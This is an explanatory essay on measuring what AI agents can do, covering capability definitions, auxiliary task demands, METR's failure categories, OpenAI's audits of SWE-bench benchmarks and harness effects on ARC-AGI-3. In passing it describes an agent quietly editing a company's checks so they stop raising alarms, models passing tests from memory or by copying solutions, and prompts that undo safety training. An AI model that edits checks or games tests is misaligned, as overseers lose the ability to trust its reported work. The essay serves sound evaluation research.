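# Designing tests that show what an AI agent can do

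## What is the difference between what an agent can do and what a test shows?

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that does a job in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers, governments and customers test agents to find out what they can do. A developer may want to know whether a new model writes better code than the last one, and a regulator may want to know whether the model could help someone break into a computer network. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) notes that several provisions of the European Union's AI Act refer to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring them.

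A test records what an agent did on certain tasks with certain tools. Most people who read the score want to know what the agent could do on tasks that nobody has given it yet, perhaps with better tools. What the agent did is usually called its performance, and what it could do is usually called its capability. The two can differ because an agent can fail a test despite having the ability being tested, or pass without having it.

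Researchers also don't fully agree on what "capability" means. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which nearly half aimed to measure something with a contested definition or no definition.

### The parts of a test

Suppose a company's program for calculating delivery dates gives the wrong date for orders placed at the end of February in a leap year. An evaluator copies the program onto an isolated computer, adds a customer's complaint, and asks an agent to fix the bug.

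The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The model is the trained network that reads and produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the text the model reads, runs the commands the model writes, keeps track of what has happened so far, and repeats this loop until the job is finished.

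The task consists of the faulty program, the complaint and the instruction to repair the program. A budget limits the run, which is one attempt from start to finish. Evaluators often state the budget in tokens, the small units in which a model reads and writes text. When the run ends, a grader checks whether it succeeded. In this example the grader is a small program, hidden from the agent, that feeds several orders to the repaired code and compares the resulting dates with the correct ones. The score is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. With fifty faults instead of one, the score is the share that the agent repaired.

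Now set what the agent is able to do beside what the grader records. There are four cases.

| | The agent passes | The agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent is able** | It traces the wrong dates to the leap-year rule and corrects the rule. | It works out the right correction, but the harness ends the run before the agent saves the file. |
| **The agent is unable** | Its model met this program and its repair during training, and it reproduces the repair without working anything out. | It changes one line after another to no effect until the budget runs out. |

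The grader records a 1 for both agents that pass and a 0 for both that fail, so the score doesn't show which agents can do the task. Adding tasks doesn't fix this by itself. Say an agent repairs 30 faults out of 50, a score of 60%. It may be able to repair exactly those 30. Or it may be able to repair 42, but have failed on 15 of them because of the harness and passed 3 others from memory. Or it may be able to repair only 18 and have passed 12 others from memory. To find out which is true, somebody has to look beyond the score, for instance by reading the record of the runs, changing the tasks or trying another harness.

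### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists faced this problem long before there were AI agents. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows of the language, from performance, which is what the speaker actually says and understands on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the difference with everyday slips. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. The same speaker easily understands a sentence about a dog that bit a cat, but gets lost when several such clauses are nested, because working memory is limited. Other failures do reflect missing knowledge, as when an English speaker who has never learned Mandarin can't understand it.

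To find out whether a subject lacks an ability or is only prevented from showing it, psychologists remove the suspected obstacle. Babies might drop their toys because they don't know that unsupported things fall, or because they can't control their hands well. So experimenters showed babies puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air. The babies stared longer at the floating objects because they had expected them to fall.

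Removing an obstacle can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees who grow up near people don't start to speak, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Since he failed even when he didn't have to speak, it became more reasonable to say that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. This kind of check matters because it's easy to call any failed test unfair.

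Firestone wants the same standard for comparisons between people and machines, and he describes three ways to meet it, all with examples from image recognition:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers and looked for changes that still fooled them. The altered cats now had doglike features, and people who saw them briefly took them for dogs too.
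- **Give people the machine's limits.** Classifiers had labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A classifier can only choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on that list, people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.
- **Fit the task to each.** People recognise an object in a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks past a certain size, and then their accuracy collapses. Classifiers seemed to decline gradually instead. But the experimenters had picked the patches to suit people. Funke and colleagues let the classifiers pick their own, and the same collapse appeared.

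Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. Firestone considered other possible explanations for the failure, found that none applied, and concluded that networks of that kind really do lack this ability.

A comparison with humans is also unfair if it scores non-human performance against an inflated idea of what people can do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against this mistake, which Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". An evaluator who fails the repair agent for missing a fault should check whether competent programmers find it.

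A harness that stops the run before the agent saves its file can hide an ability, as the baby's clumsy hand did. Evaluators call saving in time an auxiliary demand, meaning something the task requires that isn't part of the ability being tested. The evaluator can relax the limit and run the task again. If the agent still fails, there is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability, as there was with Nim.

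The analogy is weak in one respect. Linguists can describe what a speaker knows by writing down a grammar, but nobody has a comparable description of what a language model would have to know to repair programs. So it isn't obvious what the agent's competence is supposed to be, beyond its successes and failures.

### Capability as success under stated conditions

One response is to define "capability" as success under stated conditions instead of as a hidden competence. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training changes the reasoning of language models, does this with probabilities. Let P(q) be the chance that a model solves task q within a fixed compute budget. If P(q) is at least some threshold δ, the model can reliably solve the task. If P(q) is below a tiny number ε, the task is effectively impossible for the model. Tasks in between are the frontier of what the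 model is learning.

With δ at 0.8, an agent that repairs the leap-year fault in nine runs out of ten is capable of repairing it within that budget, while an agent that repairs it once in fifty runs is not. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) uses a related definition, in which a capability is a stable pattern of performance across groups of tasks that share the same structured conditions. A single failed task is then weak evidence that the agent lacks a capability, since an ambiguous instruction or an error in extracting the answer may have caused the failure.

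This view has a lot in its favour, because anyone can check such a claim without first settling what goes on inside the model. However, it deals badly with an agent that passes from memory. That agent may reproduce the repair in every run, which puts P(q) close to 1, so the threshold excludes lucky passes but not memorized ones. A defender can answer that the stated conditions should include "on programs that the model has not met before". That's sensible, but it relies on a judgement about which successes are genuine, and the definition was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

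In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin think that most people in machine learning hold a more generous version of the view, in which a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under *some* set of conditions. An agent that fails because of one bad harness can then still count as having the ability, but it becomes harder to exclude an agent that passes the test without having it.

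To show why, they imagine a man called Kevin who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have seen every one of these vases before, with its label, or he may be separating battered vases from well-kept ones, and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. In either case he sorts these vases reliably but can't detect forgeries. A language model provides an even simpler example. Suppose a user tells it to answer 57 whatever comes next, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. Under these conditions, the model gets the sum right every time without adding the two numbers.

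### Success when the agent tries

Harding and Sharadin's own account adds a condition to rule this out. A model is able to do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across the relevant tasks when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. They call a model whose output is directed at X in this way "trying" to do X, without implying that it has a will or an intention. Whether a model is trying depends only on which description best predicts what it would have produced if the input had been different.

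They turn this into a test with two parts. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to X, and stay the same when the evaluator changes something that doesn't. A model that is adding will give a different answer when 24 replaces 23, and the same answer when the word "plus" replaces the sign. The model instructed to say 57 fails the first part.

For the repair agent, the evaluator can move the fault, so that the leap-year rule is correct and the dates go wrong at New Year instead. An agent that reproduces a memorised repair will still rewrite the leap-year rule, so it fails the first half. The evaluator can also leave the fault alone and change the order date in the complaint. An agent that only made the program print the right answer for the date in the complaint, which a careless grader might accept, will now write a different patch, so it fails the second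 half.

The evaluation procedure follows from the definition. Evaluators decide what counts as success and fix in advance a test for whether the model is trying. They write many tasks, run the model on them under several sets of conditions, and discard every output that fails the test for trying. The model has the ability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining tasks under at least one set of conditions.

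This affects how refusals are counted. If the agent declines to touch the program because the complaint mentions a security hole, that run is left out, and whether the agent can repair faults remains an open question. Harding and Sharadin apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of safety training that trains a model on people's preferences between its outputs. This training makes models much less likely to try harmful things, but they argue that for most abilities it does not change how well a model does when it does try. As evidence, they point out that a little further training, or a clever prompt, brings the behaviour back.

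Discarding runs in which the agent didn't try leaves less evidence about its reliability. If the agent tries on only 4 tasks out of 50 and succeeds on all 4, the claim that it succeeds reliably is based on four cases. How much reliability is enough also depends on the ability being tested. A company may want a repair agent to succeed nineteen times out of twenty, while for a harmful ability a single success may be cause for concern.

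Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test for trying is the weak part of their account. It can be hard to say how much a task must be reworded before the model can't answer it from memory. For some abilities, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, which leaves almost nothing for the second half of the test, where the changes shouldn't matter. Behaviour alone may also fit several explanations, in which case somebody has to look inside the model.

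The test is even harder to apply to agents. Harding and Sharadin developed it for models that read a text and give an answer, and they leave open what the right test would be for systems with a language model as one component. Two runs of the repair agent on the same task will rarely produce the same patch word for word, so "the same output" has to mean something like "a patch with the same effect", and an evaluator has to decide when two patches have the same effect.

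Accounts of this type also face an old counterexample. Imagine safety training that works so well that nothing gets the model to try to produce hate speech. It seems natural to say that the model has lost the ability. Yet it may still be true that the model would succeed *if* it tried, in which case the account implies that it still has the ability. Harding and Sharadin borrow a repair from Mandelkern and colleagues, which requires that the model have some action practically available to it that would typically lead to its doing X if it tried that action. For a language model, "practically available" can mean that the model gives a reasonable probability to texts that would count as the action. The repair handles this counterexample, but it also moves the account back towards the view that only success under obtainable conditions counts.

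### Capability as a disposition

Voudouris and colleagues give the example of a wine glass, which is fragile even while it stands untouched in the cupboard, because it would break if struck hard enough. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. It depends on what would happen in various circumstances, whether or not they ever occur, and it comes in degrees. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, likewise treat abilities as dispositions to succeed, and they distinguish a standing capacity from a system's state at one moment. An agent stuck on a fault halfway through a run may still have the standing capacity to repair such faults.

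In the notation of Voudouris and colleagues, what evaluators should look for is the function

p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behaviour of interest, π stands for features of the situation and θ for features of the system. They hold the system fixed and ask how the probability of v changes with π. If the relevant features are demands, which make the behaviour harder or easier to carry out, the disposition is a capability. If they are incentives, which make the system more or less inclined to the behaviour, it is a propensity.

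The repair agent's capability might depend on how long the program is and how many files lie between the wrong date and the line that causes it. Perhaps it repairs nearly all faults that sit in one file, half of those that run through three files, and none that run through ten. Its capability is the whole relationship between these factors and how often it succeeds, which "60%" summarizes poorly.

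A test of propensity would measure whether the agent tends to repair the program or to quietly edit the company's checks so that they stop raising an alarm. The agent may be quite capable of both. Which one it does may depend on whether the instructions stress a deadline or mention that a colleague will read the changes. Tests of capability and propensity therefore have to vary different things, even if they use the same program.

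Voudouris and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bare percentage. In their example, someone without a theory of heat dips eight indicators into a cup of tea: marked tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate, and a couple of hands. Five of the eight respond, so the person reports the tea's temperature as 62.5%. The number rises with hotter tea, but it also depends on which indicators were in the kitchen, and it doesn't predict how a ninth would respond. A benchmark score has the same problem when nobody knows what makes the benchmark's tasks hard.

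Their account is the most informative one about an agent whose success is partial, which is most agents. It asks a lot in return. Evaluators need to know which features of a task make it demanding, and Voudouris and colleagues admit that mature theories of this do not exist for AI systems. (They propose a procedure for making progress anyway, which belongs with the methods for turning task results into a statement about ability.)

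It can also be hard to tell demands from incentives. Suppose an agent gives up after ten minutes on every long program. Length makes the work harder, so the failures look like a limit of capability. But if the agent would have finished after a plain instruction to keep going, the failures look more like a propensity to stop early. This is again Harding and Sharadin's question of whether the agent was trying. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that demands and incentives may not be the only useful division, and mention the available time and tools as features that may need separate treatment.

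### An agent that succeeds only with a better harness

Suppose next that the agent repairs 15 of the 50 faults with a harness that shows the model only the first 200 lines of each file. With a second harness, which lets the model search the whole program and rerun it after every change, the agent repairs 40. If the model is the same in both cases, was it able to repair the additional 25 all along?

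If capability is success under stated conditions, there are two true statements here, one for each harness, and there is nothing further to ask.

Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training sets. Everything else, including the harness, counts as background conditions. Their account requires only that some suitable conditions exist, so it implies that the model had the ability all along and the first harness kept it from showing. But they add that a feature that stays fixed across all tests of a model may reasonably count as part of the model, and that a very complex harness creates a new model. They regard where to draw the line between model and background as largely a matter of convention.

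Voudouris and colleagues treat a model with tools as a different subject from the same model alone, with different capabilities, much as a glass in a protective box differs from the glass alone. Both are worth measuring, as long as the evaluator makes clear which one a result describes. This fits the textbook definition of an agent as a model plus a harness, so changing the harness makes a different agent.

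Everyone expects 15 repairs with the first harness and 40 with the second. They disagree only about whether the second harness removed an obstacle or supplied part of the skill. Letting the model see the whole program seems to remove an obstacle. A harness that ran a separate fault-finding program and gave the model the faulty line would supply part of the skill, and it would be odd to conclude from the score that the model can find faults. Many harnesses fall between these two cases, and reporting exactly what the harness did is more useful than arguing about how much credit the model deserves.

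The choice does matter when evaluators compare two models. Using the same harness and prompts for both can be unfair, because a set-up that suits one model may hamper the other. Harding and Sharadin would give each model the conditions in which it does best, much as Firestone would. To exclude prompts that give the answer away, they rely on the test for whether a model is trying. A company that plans to use one particular harness wants to know which model does better in that harness, and Harding and Sharadin also allow for such narrower claims. In their example, a model deployed with a content filter that blocks every harmful output keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks that ability as deployed.

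The phrase "suitable conditions" needs limits, because without them every system would count as able to do everything. Harding and Sharadin describe a program that picks each token at random. It has a tiny chance of writing the correct patch, so with unlimited attempts and a grader to pick out a correct one, it would repair every fault. With unlimited help, the prompt can contain the finished repair. With unlimited further training, the model can learn whatever it lacked. Harding and Sharadin would call the result a new model, though, and would treat success after very little training only as indirect evidence about the old one.

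An agent's true capability is always relative to the help, budget and training it is allowed. For the repair agent, the full claim is that this model repairs about four in five faults of this kind when it has a harness that lets it search and rerun the program, a stated limit on tokens per run, and no further training.

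## What in a task can hide an ability that the agent has?

Saving a file in time is only one of the auxiliary demands that can make a capable agent fail. Suppose the leap-year task contains four others. The grader accepts dates only in the form 2028-03-01, but the repaired program prints "1 March 2028". The request in the complaint, "sort out the February orders", could mean correcting the rule or correcting the orders. The tool for editing files crashes whenever a line contains an accented letter. Finally, the company treats Saturday orders as Monday orders, but nobody wrote this down because everyone there knows it. An agent that understands leap years could fail for any of these reasons.

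Auxiliary demands differ from difficulty. Hu and Frank (2024) explain this with arithmetic in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but the difficulty is still arithmetic. Putting the same sum into a word problem adds a demand for reading, so a failure may have nothing to do with arithmetic. Removing an auxiliary demand therefore makes the test a purer measure of the ability, but not always an easier test.

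An agent that misunderstands its instructions can seem to lack an ability that it has. In an n-back task, the subject goes through a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. GPT-3.5 scored worse on the 2-back and 3-back versions, and Gong and colleagues concluded that it has a limited working memory, as people do. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) tested a range of open-source models on the same tasks and found that poor scores came at least partly from models failing to understand the task or to keep following it.

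### The same test with more and fewer demands

In a controlled experiment, Hu and Frank tested each of four abilities in two ways, one with more auxiliary demands than the other. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and in the low-demand versions the experimenter reads those probabilities directly instead of asking the model a question.

| Ability | Example | High-demand version | Low-demand version |
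|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Continue a pattern in a grid of digits | The model writes the missing digits | The experimenter compares the probabilities of a fixed list of answers |
| Reflective reasoning | A chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. What does the coat cost? | The model writes its answer | The experimenter compares the probabilities of the right answer ($1.50) and the tempting wrong one |
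| Word prediction | Find the last word of a short passage | A prompt asks which word comes next, and the experimenter measures the probability of the right word | The experimenter measures the right word's probability straight after the passage |
| Grammar | "Rachelle had bought that chair" against "Rachelle had bought that chairs" | A prompt asks which sentence is more correct, 1 or 2 | The experimenter compares the probabilities of the two sentences |

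They tested 13 models from five families, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The low-demand versions generally produced the better results. For the three abilities scored as right or wrong, Hu and Frank measured the gap as a difference in log odds:

gap = ln(p_low / (1 − p_low)) − ln(p_high / (1 − p_high))

Here p_low and p_high are the shares of correct answers on the low-demand and high-demand versions. In an invented example, a small model with a p_low of 50% and a p_high of 20% has a gap of about 1.4, and a large model with 90% and 80% has a gap of about 0.8. For word prediction, the gap is the difference between the right word's log probabilities on the two versions.

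The gap tended to shrink as models grew. A statistical test for an interaction between model size and test version supported this for analogical reasoning (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, less firmly, grammar (p = 0.046). The trend for reflective reasoning was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The Pythia family was an exception, whose gap stayed roughly flat across sizes in most tests. Hu and Frank suspect this is because its developers trained it on about a tenth as much data as the others.

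Training had a similar effect to size. Hu and Frank tested a single 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo, on analogies and word prediction at ten points during its training. The low-demand versions of the tests showed both abilities earlier. So the size or stage of training at which an ability seems to appear depends partly on the test.

Hu and Frank suggest that added demands lower small models' scores more because a model needs some capacity to interpret the question, or to remember an intermediate result while it reads further, on top of what it needs to solve the problem itself. A large model has enough for both. This explanation is plausible and fits what psychologists see in children, but the experiment didn't look inside the models to confirm it. Hu and Frank also acknowledge that they define a demand only informally.

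### Do newer models show the gap?

These were early and mostly small models. None was an agent, and none had received the further training in following instructions that every current agent receives.

In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) tested Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen-7B, each with and without instruction training. Besides asking the models questions and comparing probabilities, they trained a simple classifier to tell good sentences from bad ones using only a model's internal activity. On syntax, the classifier scored 97%, while the models answered direct questions correctly only 56.1% of the time. Instruction training barely changed the classifier's score but improved the models' answers about grammar, which narrowed the gap. It made little difference on questions of meaning.

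The 41-point gap probably overstates how much ability the question hid, because a classifier can pick up information in a model that the model never uses. Comparing probabilities, which requires no extra training, gave results in between.

Better prompts might also narrow the gap between prompting and direct measurement. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023), which preceded these experiments, found that direct measurement nearly always did best. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) points out that Hu and Levy compared only basic versions of each method.

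Hu and Frank couldn't include commercial models whose token probabilities outsiders can't see, so their experiment is hard to repeat on the strongest systems. A plain multiple-choice question probably doesn't confuse those systems as it confused a 1-billion-parameter model. But strong agents face other auxiliary demands, such as guessing the name that a hidden test expects for a function.

### Doubting failures as well as successes

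Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers readily question a language model's success but accept a failure as evidence that the model lacks the ability. Psychologists who study people worry about both kinds of misleading result, such as the student who passes by cheating and the student who knows the material but panics and fails. Millière and Rathkopf find the motive understandable, since many researchers want to avoid crediting machines with human qualities on thin evidence. But researchers can't correct a bias in favour of machines by adopting one against them.

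Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled sentences with several nested clauses better than models did. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When Lampinen put a few worked examples into the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

Millière and Rathkopf call a task demand auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. People can disagree about whether a demand meets the second condition. Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave models puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", and the models matched or beat the average person. When Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, the models did worse, and the two researchers concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason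 by analogy. Webb and his co-authors replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which language models do badly without running code. The two sides disagree about whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy or a separate obstacle. An experimenter can at least test how much counting matters by giving the model a tool that counts and checking whether it still fails.

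The opposite worry is that a test with few demands overstates a model's ability. This came up in a dispute over 80 English sentences. Dentella and colleagues asked several models whether each sentence was grammatically correct, and the models said yes too often and failed to pick out the bad ones. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) instead compared the probabilities of matched good and bad sentences, and the models did very well. *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) objected that this applies a different standard to models than to people, who judge one sentence at a time. If models must also judge each sentence alone, using a single probability cut-off to separate good from bad, even the best cut-off gives 60% accuracy for one model and 58% for another, which is about what they scored when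 asked directly. Critics did the same with the probabilities from Hu and Frank's 13 models and got between 55% and 61%.

I'd be careful with the cut-off too, though, because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how rare its words are.

Matched pairs hold those things equal. They show that the models distinguish "chair" from "chairs" in Rachelle's sentence, but not that a model could proofread a letter, where nobody supplies the correct version for comparison.

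Hu and Frank's own results contain a similar case. On the reflective problems, the small models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting wrong one, which counts as a success in the low-demand version. But they gave much higher probabilities to other, odd answers, so this success probably doesn't show reflective reasoning.

Whether a demand is auxiliary depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. An evaluator could show the repair agent four patches and ask which one fixes the leap-year fault. The agent would not have to write a patch, and success would show that it can recognise a good repair. But a company that wants the agent to write patches needs a test that includes writing them, because writing is part of the ability it wants to measure.

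### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, sorts failures by how easily somebody could fix them, as part of its longer procedure for bringing out an agent's abilities.

A spurious failure has a simple fix that works on nearly every task. In one of METR's examples, a bug in the agent's software cuts off part of the instructions. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept. A tradeoff has an easy fix for the task at hand, but the fix may hurt performance on other tasks. For example, an agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would fix that run but hurt others in which careful checking helped.

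Under METR's guidelines, evaluators fix every spurious failure, even one that first appears in the final test, and either rerun the task or count the run as a success. They try to fix real failures on practice tasks, but count any that remain in the final test as failures. They can treat a tradeoff as either a spurious failure or a real one.

Bugs are always spurious. Bad habits of the agent are harder to classify, and METR offers three signs that a habit is spurious:

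- An attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject can spot and correct it.
- A model of GPT-4's level could learn to identify examples with high accuracy.
- The failure recurs, and mostly in the same direction.

Suppose the repair agent keeps giving up with most of its token budget unspent. If it always underestimates how much is left, stating the remaining budget in the prompt may fix the problem. If it guesses too high on some tasks and too low on others, METR would call the failure real. A real failure may still be fixable, since METR includes failures that better tools might fix with a lot of work.

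METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses. When it published them, it hadn't run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three categories are natural groups or behave as expected. The procedure also leans towards crediting the agent. An evaluator may turn a spurious failure into a success fairly freely, but may alter and rerun a suspicious success only after finding a clear bug or showing that people now find the task easier than before. METR set this limit because somebody who wanted a low score could otherwise dismiss successes as spurious. Leaning this way makes sense when testing whether a model is dangerous, but it suits a customer choosing a repair agent less well, because the customer will have to deal with the agent's failures.

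### Graders that reject correct work

A grader that rejects a correct answer causes what METR calls a spurious failure. Two audits OpenAI published in 2026 show how common this can be, even in tests that developers used to compare their best models.

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, consists of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the report and the program, and hidden tests check whether its change works. Those tests come from the project's own fix. Many of the original problems were faulty, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to each, and kept 500, which it released in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

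By early 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had stalled at around 80%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran its model o3 on the problems 64 times and selected the 138 that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

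Most of the flaws were of two types. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One report described a request to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the report, so many valid solutions failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the report. One set of tests covered three separate faults in a mathematical function, but the report described only one.

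The 59.4% is a share of only the problems OpenAI examined, which were ones its own model had struggled with. It comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible, an agent that solved everything else would score 83.6%, just 2.7 points above the best score at the time, 80.9%.

Some models could still pass the faulty problems because they had seen them before. All the frontier models that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the report, for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the report didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

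OpenAI told developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Later in 2026 it audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. In one review of those 286, AI agents examined the program, ran the tests and studied the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. In the other, five engineers judged each task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

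| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| How OpenAI chose tasks for close review | o3 failed to solve them consistently | An automated filter flagged them |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 |
| Faulty tasks found | 82 | 200 (agents and a researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 69.9% or 87.1% |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

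The 59.4% and 30% figures aren't comparable because the samples differ. Both audits could also have missed faults in the tasks they didn't review closely.

Some SWE-bench Pro tasks classed as broken can make an agent look more able than it is, because their weak tests let an incomplete repair pass. This was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. Agents were passing some of the broken tasks, since the best pass rate had reached 80.3%, which would be impossible if 27% of the tasks rejected every solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

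OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests, since that makes its models look better. But a comment in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, some because the tests required exact class names.

### Designing tasks that hide less

Both benchmarks reused work that programmers had done for another purpose. Contributors to an open-source project settle many details in conversation, and the tests they write check one particular change. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks for testing models. That should help, but these tasks can still contain demands that their writers didn't notice.

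The best way to find faults in a task that could hide an ability is to have people do the task. Competent programmers who didn't help write it should get exactly what the agent will get, and their repairs should go through the same grader. If a correct repair fails because a function doesn't have the name the test expects, the evaluator can put the name in the instructions or change the test. Reading the task isn't enough. Three engineers reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified, but they missed faults in at least 82 of them.

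A pilot with people will miss obstacles that people find trivial, such as counting letters or getting past a website that blocks automated visitors. It can also miss information that people use without noticing, like the company's rule about Saturdays. To find these problems, evaluators have to read the agent's failed runs. METR asks them to read every run in the final test that fell short of full marks and write down why. Frequent failures on easy tasks are a warning sign, and so are very different scores on the same task. If an agent gets 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, the instructions may have more than one reasonable interpretation.

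The evaluator can remove the demands that the claim doesn't cover. If the claim is that the agent can repair date faults, the grader should accept any clear date format, or the instructions should specify one. The Saturday rule is less obvious. A company would expect a new employee to ask about the rule or find it in old orders, so it may want to keep the rule in the test if the agent is meant to take over the whole job. When it's unclear whether a demand belongs, the evaluator can run the task both ways, as Hu and Frank did, and report both scores. If the agent repairs 30 of the 50 faults under the strict date format and 38 when any format will do, the company can decide whether the eight lost repairs matter.

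## How much do the software and machines around the model change the score?

An evaluator can remove every unfair demand from a task and still get a misleading score, because the score also depends on the model's harness and the computer it runs on. In the invented example of the repair agent, a better harness more than doubled the score. In real tests, changing only the harness has moved a model's score by between 0 and about 80 percentage points. The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games, on which one model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

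### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, describes the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each task is a game the player has never seen. The screen is a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning, then apply what it learned on the easy first level to the harder ones.

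Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Their play also sets the standard for scoring. Let h be the median number of actions among the people who finished a level, and a the number of actions that the agent needed. The agent's score for the level is

(h / a)²

with a limit on the credit for beating people. If people need 10 actions and the agent needs 100, it scores 1%. A level that the agent doesn't finish counts as zero, and later levels count more than earlier ones. An agent that finished every level with twice as many actions as people would score only 25%, so a low score can mean that the agent failed most levels or that it finished them slowly.

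Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, which it calls semi-private because it has to send them to the companies that run the models. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the highest score among the leading models it tested was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

All of them played through the same simple harness. Its prompt contained the screen, a statement that the model was playing a game and should win, and a request for an action. The model had no tools. Its visible reply carried over to the next turn.

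### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, which surprised its developers because the model had beaten commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes much of the low score to the model's memory.

Current models write private reasoning before they answer. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including Sol's early moves.

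OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the private reasoning from one turn to the next. Compaction replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary instead of deleting it. With these settings, Sol raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3% and wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

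The 38.3% and the 7.8% aren't comparable because they came from different games. It's also unclear which set is harder. The paper that introduced the benchmark calls the public games easier, but ARC Prize's current testing policy calls them harder.

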